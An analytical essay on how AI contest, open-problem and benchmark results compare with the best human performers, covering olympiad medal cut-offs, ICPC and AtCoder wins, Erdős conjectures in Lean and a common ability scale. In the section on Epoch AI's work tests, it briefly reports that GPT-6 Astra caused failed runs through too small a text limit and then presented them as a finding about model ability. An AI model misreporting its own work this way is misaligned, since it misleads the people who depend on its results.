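A contest tests people when they are close to their best. The problems are new, the contestants have trained for years and badly want to win, the same judges mark everyone, and the organisers publish the scores. AI systems have now outscored every human entrant in two major programming contests and earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

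But contests last only hours, and the best-known ones admit only students. Unsolved mathematical problems, by contrast, have been open to all mathematicians, often for decades. An AI that solves one has done something no person had managed, though a few such solutions are little evidence of how it compares with experts on other problems.

### How a contest finds strong candidates

Exam makers usually test whichever experts volunteer, while a major contest selects its finalists from a huge field. According to the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 60,948 students competed in its 2026 season for places in the World Finals, which have room for three-member teams from up to 140 universities. Fewer than 1% of the students get through. The winners' score still includes some luck, but it is a much better guide to the best that eligible students can do than the top score among ten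 volunteers.

Contests also publish enough detail for outsiders to check a claim about rank. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), for example, gives the British team's marks on each problem, so anyone can compare an AI with individual team members problem by problem.

The main statistical weakness of contests is that they have few problems. The mathematical olympiad has six, and a candidate who could solve only 61% of similar problems would have a 5% chance of solving all of them (0.61⁶). On the twelve problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals, a candidate with a success rate of 78% would have the same chance of a perfect score.

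### A gold medal for 27th place

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is for people under 20. Contestants write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42. Both solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6, according to the software developer Simon Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Three of the six British contestants had exactly the same marks.

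Google's and OpenAI's results were graded differently. IMO coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, according to Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI had not entered the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and tested its model on the problems itself. Former olympiad medallists reviewed OpenAI's proofs, according to MWN Lifestyle. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access.

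Even official markers grade only the finished proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president said the organisation could not validate the AI companies' methods. The article also notes that a model may make many attempts and submit the best one, which a student has no time to do.

A score of 35 was just enough for gold. The IMO's *Results* page lists 72 gold medals among 630 contestants. A comment in ilreb's Hacker News thread quotes a count of 46 people who scored exactly 35, so the other 26 gold medallists scored higher. Five of them had full marks. The AI systems would have tied with those 46 contestants for 27th place.

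The size of that tie also affected which medal the AI scores earned. The organisers aim to give gold to about one contestant in twelve, which would have been 52 or 53 people. Because everyone on the same score gets the same medal, they could award either 26 golds or 72. If they had awarded 26, with a cut-off of 36, the same AI scores would have earned silver.

The cut-off also changes from year to year. A contestant needed 24 points for gold in 2021 and all 42 in 1987. A gold medal reflects a contestant's rank in that year's field, so "gold-medal level" isn't a fixed level of skill.

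Nobody could score above 35 without earning at least one point on problem 6, so the whole gap between the AI systems and the people ahead of them came from that one problem. This is weak evidence about how they would compare on other difficult problems, but it does show that neither system won this contest.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

An earlier AI result shows how much a rank depends on who else took the exam. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam, which most lawyers must pass to practise, with a score in about the top 10% of test-takers. Eric Martínez's *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) compared the same score, 298 out of 400, with those of several groups.

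| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July test-takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Many people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and as a group they score well below the July candidates. Comparing GPT-4 with them made it look much stronger. Among people who passed, slightly more than half did better than GPT-4, and about 85% did better on the essays. The people who passed are mostly new lawyers, so these results don't show how GPT-4 compares with the best lawyers in the country.

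The choice of comparison group also matters for the 2025 olympiad, where a score of 35 beat 89% of the contestants but none of the gold medallists. The olympiad's organisers publish the scores, so readers can choose the group themselves, whereas Martínez had to reconstruct parts of the bar exam's score distribution from summary figures.

### Full marks in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, announced that their models had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu says that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. In unofficial tests, Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to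 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks for all four.

| Year | Best AI score | Contestants with a higher score | Contestants with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 58 of 609 | |
| 2025 | 35 | 26 of 630 | 5 |
| 2026 | 42 | 0 of 666 | 7 |

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned the 2024 score, which was one point short of gold, and took two to three days on the problems. The column of higher human scores comes from the medal counts, since everyone with at least 29 points received gold that year.

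Seven contestants also scored 42 in 2026, two of them on the US team, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). The maximum score is 42, so an AI system could at best tie with these seven. The models may be far better than any of them, or slightly worse but well suited to that year's six problems. A harder exam could separate the models from the contestants.

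An AI system that ties with the best contestants may still be worse than the best human solvers of olympiad problems. The strongest solvers may be former medallists in their twenties, who are too old to enter. Professional mathematicians know far more mathematics than the contestants, but many would probably score lower because they have not practised solving unfamiliar problems in about 90 minutes each. Nobody has tested either group on the 2026 paper under contest conditions, so the highest score adults could get is unknown.

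### AI wins in programming

At the ICPC World Finals, each team of three students shares one computer for five hours. Judges accept or reject each program a team submits, and the team can try again after a rejection. Teams are ranked by how many problems they solve, then by time, with a 20-minute penalty for each rejected attempt on a problem they eventually solve. Two teams can therefore solve the same number of problems without tying for first place, unlike contestants with equal top scores at the IMO.

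OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC finals. It had five hours and received the problems in the same PDF as the students, and an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). CPHOF, a website that records programming contest results, lists the human scores.

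| Candidate | Problems solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's system | 12 |
| St. Petersburg State University, the champions | 11 |
| All human teams, pooled | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that Gemini solved one problem that no human team did. The champions solved the other eleven, so the pooled human score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was also eleven. OpenAI's system beat that score and therefore every individual team's.

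Gemini's result was also good enough for gold but not for first place. The ICPC gives gold medals to the top four teams. Gemini solved ten problems. One team solved more and two solved the same number, so Gemini would have placed between second and fourth, depending on its time.

OpenAI beat the champions by one problem. The formula for comparing two candidates item by item gives a lead of 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +24. The interval is rough because there were so few problems, but it includes zero, so the win may not reflect greater ability. The champions probably had some luck too, since they were the best of many teams.

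GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the twelfth on its ninth submission. The extra attempts were within the rules, since students may resubmit too. But the students had to share one computer, while an AI system can work on several problems in parallel.

ICPC contestants must be students, and nobody may enter after competing in two World Finals. The winners are therefore the best of those still eligible, and stronger programmers may have already left the competition. There is no 2026 result yet because ICPC now lists the "2026" World Finals in Dubai for 4–9 April 2027.

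The AtCoder World Tour Finals don't have this problem, because they bring together top competitive programmers whether or not they are students. In July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match there against the finalists. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The human finalists together solved at most three of the problems, since none of them solved the other two. They had a good reason to try, because anyone who finished first and beat the AI would win a special prize of 600,000 yen.

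This is probably the clearest contest win for AI over top human experts, though it rests on only five problems. If the AI and the best human had been equally able and their results had differed on two problems, there would have been a one-in-four chance that the AI solved both and the human solved neither. But luck is a less convincing explanation here than it would be after a narrow win over a few volunteers, because the margin was large and the field was strong.

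The time limit leaves more room for doubt. After two hours, none of the finalists had solved more than one problem, and the AI needed about three hours for one of the hardest. Some finalists might have solved the remaining problems if they had been given another day. At AtCoder's 2025 finals in heuristic programming, where contestants spend ten hours improving their solutions, an OpenAI model led early, but a programmer known as FakePsyho overtook it and the model finished second. That contest was of a different kind and involved an earlier model, so the result doesn't show that people would have caught up in 2026.

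### Problems that nobody has solved

People have already had as much time as they wanted to work on an unsolved problem. Epoch AI recommends such problems for testing models that have become too capable for exams aimed at top human experts. It launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, according to its *AI in math*. Its problems come from working mathematicians, and people have tried and failed to solve them.

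Marking is difficult when nobody knows the answer. FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph or a polynomial with certain properties. A mathematician may have searched for one for months, but each of the 50 problems has its own program that can test a proposed object.

These programs can fail to recognise correct solutions, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers were not reliable enough. Some problems may also have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Epoch AI's estimate that this is true of 10–40% of the collection, which would make the highest possible score between 30 and 45 of the 50 problems. Epoch AI doubts that a simple accuracy score suits tasks like these and regards each problem as a case study.

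FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September 2026, does produce a score. Its 68 conjectures come from a website about problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, selected them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each had to be a problem whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model can earn the point by showing that a conjecture is false, which avoids the main weakness of FrontierMath: Open Problems. In the standard test, a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers but has no internet access.

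GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models in the test, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this test, but the result did not count because it cost $405. The testers had measured spending at an older model's prices and later discovered that Astra had a larger budget than they intended.

Adamczewski and Bloom also ran less systematic tests of Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, it solved five conjectures.

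| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The two conjectures that Astra solved in the standard test were #74 and #126, and it succeeded every time it tried them. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain its lead over the other models, which solved none, even though a difference of two is small. All 172 completed attempts at 56 of the still unsolved conjectures failed. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the standard test.

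### What a solution proves

If the formal statement matches the original problem, an accepted Lean proof settles whether the conjecture is true, without relying on an answer key that could contain an expert's mistake. Bloom reviewed the formal statements that an automated system had produced for the test, and the others came from an existing public library.

A solution to an open problem also shows that the AI went further on that problem than anyone had in published work. On an ordinary exam, this would be like beating the whole profession's combined score on one question. The comparison is demanding because people could use libraries, work together and take as many years as they wanted.

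Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the solution to a famous problem may be a small change to an existing method that everyone happened to miss, rather than a deep new idea. They also distinguish solving a problem from finding one worth solving, which is often the harder part of research.

The human score of zero on unsolved problems means more the harder people have tried to solve them. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure, and mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. Some had solutions that were simple variations on familiar techniques. A problem that two people looked at for an afternoon may have gone unsolved only because few people were interested in it.

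The record is much better for conjecture #1, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that if such a set has n members, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Other mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, so the conjecture is false.

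Papers like these are evidence that capable people made serious attempts. Exam makers should document them, along with any prizes, partial results and statements from mathematicians who tried and gave up. The record will still be incomplete, because people rarely publish failed approaches. An earlier AI project resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or about 3%, which is close to Astra's score. But its set included variants and parts of problems that nobody had selected for difficulty, so its result is much weaker evidence of research ability than Astra's.

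Choosing only unsolved problems also resembles the adversarial filtering behind Humanity's Last Exam, except that it removes problems people can solve instead of problems AI models can solve. Suppose mathematicians can solve 900 of 1,000 problems, and an AI can solve 400 of those 900 and 3 of the other 100. On a test made from the last 100, the AI would score 3% and the mathematicians zero, even though the mathematicians can solve more than twice as many of the 1,000 problems. So outscoring people on unsolved problems doesn't show that an AI would outscore them on ordinary ones.

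A low score on unsolved problems doesn't count against AI superiority on ordinary exams either. Astra's 3% is higher than the recorded human score of zero, and the models that solved nothing tied with the experts. The same model solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which have known answers. Whether it exceeds the best experts on that tier is a separate question from how many problems it can solve that no one has solved before.

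The format may also understate a model's ability. A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's mathematical library doesn't contain. It gets no credit for a useful partial result. And some of the conjectures could be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions.

Mathematicians could produce a fairer human score by taking the same list and recording how many conjectures they solve over the next year without AI, how many people try, and how long they spend. That experiment is becoming harder to run. By Epoch AI's count, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, so solutions found entirely without AI may soon be unusual.

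AI has also helped settle well-known open questions outside controlled tests. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map. He reported using Claude Fable 5 to find it.

That model was one of the four that solved none of the Erdős conjectures in the standard test. The two results are compatible, because people announce successes and rarely mention failures. Adamczewski and Bloom add that such announcements often leave out what the attempts cost and how much a mathematician guided the search. We therefore can't infer from one such success how often the model would solve such problems alone.

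## Can results from many exams supply a missing human ceiling?

Contests and unsolved problems cover only a few skills in mathematics and programming. On most other exams, nobody has tested the strongest experts. Schools have long faced a milder version of this problem when comparing two students who sat different exams. If enough other students sat both exams, their results show how much harder one is than the other, and the school can put everyone on a common scale.

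Researchers now rank AI models this way. One group has added people to the scale and estimated the level of the best human performers, but that estimate comes from only two human scores.

### One ability, one difficulty

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 exams. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Each model m has one ability, C(m), and each exam b has a difficulty, D(b), and a slope, α(b). The expected score is

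score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, applied to whole exams and with a slope added. An AI model whose ability equals the exam's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker one close to zero and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. It is steeper when an exam's items are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

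A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an exam about what pronouns refer to.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two exams with the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.21 for the ARC-AGI puzzles and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. GPT-5's ability is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both, so its expected scores are

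ARC-AGI: 1/(1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%

WeirdML: 1/(1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

The formula also works in reverse. A candidate who scores s on an exam has an estimated ability of

C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

That ability then predicts the candidate's score on every other exam on the scale, including those the candidate never took. The predictions are fairly good for AI models, accounting for about four fifths of the variation between models on exams with more than 40 known scores. If the same held for people, a few expert scores on a few exams would be enough to predict the rest.

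### Entering people as if they were models

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to use results from many exams to supply a missing human ceiling. It sorted published human scores into groups and treated each group as another model in the data. It left out eight of the 38 exams, and most of those eight were tests of common sense.

| Group | Estimated ability | Human scores behind it |
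|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU, ScienceQA, TriviaQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond (two scores), MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | MATH, GeoBench |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, above the domain experts and a little below the committee. The lab fitted a straight line through the best models at each date and projected that AI would reach the top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The lab warns that human data are sparse and that readers should take the date "with a grain of salt".

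The top performer is 1.56 units above the committee, a bigger gap than the one between skilled generalists and domain experts. But the top performer and the committee have no exam in common, so the data include no direct comparison between them. It would also be remarkable for one person to outperform a panel of experts by that much.

The committee's level is itself doubtful. One of its two scores is the pooled 35% from the FrontierMath contest. The other is how often human experts agreed with one another on a finance exam, which isn't a score on the exam.

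### Two scores at the top

The top-performer level of 4.53 comes from the olympiad medallist's 90% on 20 MATH problems and a top player's 90% on GeoBench, an exam about recognising where a picture was taken. The MATH score can't explain such a high level, because OpenAI's o1 beat the medallist's score and Ho and colleagues put o1's ability at only 2.28. MATH alone would place the medallist near o1, so the other two units or so must come mainly from GeoBench.

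A hypothetical example shows how one score can dominate in this way. Someone scores 90% on two exams. Exam A has a difficulty of 1.8 and a slope of 4, and exam B has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 1.

| Assumed ability | Predicted score on A | Predicted score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.35 (fits A exactly) | 90% | 46% |
| 4.70 (fits B exactly) | almost 100% | 90% |

The score predicted from the lower ability is off by 44 points on exam B, while the score predicted from the higher ability is off by only 10 on exam A. A program that minimises the squared errors therefore produces an estimate very close to 4.70, and exam A has almost no influence. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so overestimating someone's ability adds very little to the error on an easy exam.

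The same flatness makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in the person's score. If the person had scored 95% on exam B instead of 90%, the estimated ability would rise by 0.75, to about 5.4. According to Ho and colleagues, the best AI models gained about 0.55 units a year, so those five percentage points would make the forecasted date more than a year later. The lab's interval is only ten months wide, so it allows for little uncertainty about the human level.

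Errors in the answer key cause a related problem, because the basic formula assumes that a sufficiently able candidate's score approaches 100%. If 5% of the answers in exam B's key were wrong, a flawless candidate would score 95%, and the formula would estimate their ability at about 5.4, the same as for someone who got 5% of the questions wrong under a correct key.

The scale also merges the mathematician and the GeoBench player into one candidate and predicts that candidate's score on every other exam. An ability of 4.53 predicts a score of 99% on any exam with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, whether the subject is biology or mathematics. But an olympiad medal is no evidence that someone can answer graduate-level questions in molecular biology.

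### The forecast a year later

GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 at its release in September 2026, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. We can compare this with the forecast by a rough conversion. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 ECI points, or about 24 points per unit. Counting upwards from GPT-5, this gives:

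| Candidate | Lab's scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.81 | 150 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | about 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 3.5 | 166 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | about 191 |

The conversion assumes that a unit means the same on both versions of the scale. This is only approximately true, because the lab fitted its version to a different set of exams.

On these figures, Astra comfortably passed the committee and covered about two fifths of the distance from GPT-5 to the top performer. The index rose 16 points in the 13 months between the two models. At that pace, AI would reach 191 around May 2028, slightly after the lab's interval ends. So progress on the index has been a little slower than the forecast implied, but not by enough to refute it.

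On the exams themselves, however, AI had beaten the medallist's MATH score long before anyone made the forecast, and Astra's 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier is far above the pooled 35% that helped to define the committee. Neither result proves that AI exceeds the best mathematicians, but if AI does reach 4.53 on this scale in 2027 or 2028, that date will be very weak evidence of when it overtook them.

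Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that adding new models and exams can also change the values of older models, because the program fits all models and exams together. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points when Lee compared it with Astra, and 166 by late October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The value for a human group with only two scores could presumably change much more if new results changed the estimated slope of either exam.

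### Different things are hard for people and for AI

The lab also fitted the scale to all the exams, including the eight it had left out. Average people then ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

This happened because the scale measures an exam's difficulty by how badly AI models do on it. Many common-sense exams were hard for the models in the data but easy for people. On one about everyday physics, three volunteers answered every question correctly. Ordinary people did well on these exams, so the program estimated their ability as very high. Experts mostly took scientific exams, on which AI models had already done well, so their estimates didn't reflect the common sense that they surely have too.

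Suppose a common-sense exam has a difficulty of 3 for AI, a science exam has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 2. An average person scores 84% on the common-sense exam, and a chemist scores 75% on the science exam.

| Candidate | Estimated ability | Predicted common-sense score | Predicted science score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 3.83 | 84% (actual) | 97% |
| Chemist | 2.55 | 29% | 75% (actual) |

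Both predictions are absurd. The average person would fail most of the science exam, and the chemist would probably do at least as well as anyone else at common sense.

The lab suspects that missing data caused expert groups to rank below the average person. To test this, it filled some of the gaps with its own estimates of what people would score. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average person, but the lab still thought the average person ranked too high.

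More data would correct the order of the groups, but not the mismatch between the scale and human scores. If the chemist in the example also took the common-sense exam and scored 84%, the best-fitting ability would rise from 2.55 to about 3.7. The scale would then predict 97% on the science exam, where the chemist scored 75%. No single number fits both results, because the common-sense exam is harder than the science exam for AI but easier for people.

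People learn about objects, space and other people's intentions before they learn any chemistry. The lab says we can safely assume that someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can also answer a common-sense question. A language model learns largely from text, which may be why a well-documented fact about an obscure molecule can be easier for it than a question about where a rolling ball will end up. NIST's results on GPQA Diamond suggest that the order of difficulty may also differ between people and models within a single science exam.

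Leaving out the common-sense exams restores the expected order, with average people at the bottom and top performers at the top. But the lab chose which exams to drop partly by whether people and AI seemed to find the same things hard, so the resulting order is weak evidence that the scale works for people.

An inferred ceiling will therefore be too high for an exam on which people do worse than AI models with the same estimated ability, and too low for one on which people do better. The only way to tell which error applies to a particular exam is to test strong experts on it, which the scale was supposed to make unnecessary.

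The gap between the two orders may be shrinking. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of puzzle exams designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. But Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important areas, though its work is often at an expert's level. Mollick adds that the weaknesses are harder to describe than they used to be because they are no longer simple errors.

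### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

One number doesn't fully describe AI models either. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming exam and worse on GeoBench, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. In Lee's figures for September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on an index made only from software engineering exams. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used a separate benchmark of 206 professional tasks, also ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering.

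The differences are larger on Epoch AI's own work. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. Graders marked the results against a rubric they would also use for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

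That was still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

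In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two successors in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

If we treat the work test as one more exam on the common scale, we can estimate the gap we should expect between the two models. Scores of 82% and 65% differ by 0.90 in log-odds, which is ln(0.82/0.18) minus ln(0.65/0.35). Dividing by the test's slope gives a gap of about 4 ECI points if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI and 11 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, that is three to nine months of AI progress that does not appear in the overall index.

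Chance may explain part of the gap. If there were 11 tasks, as in October, and the lead varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average lead would have a standard error of about 6 points. The 95% interval would run from about 5 to 29 points, so Fable 5.2 would probably be ahead, but by an uncertain amount.

The test results also conflict with the human levels on the lab's scale. The rough conversion above places GPT-6 Astra well above a committee of domain experts, yet it couldn't complete any of these tasks to the standard of one employee. This is partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Excluding work that AI can already do lowers its score, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. The 100% mark is also a standard rather than a measured human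 score, and some employees' work might fall short of it too.
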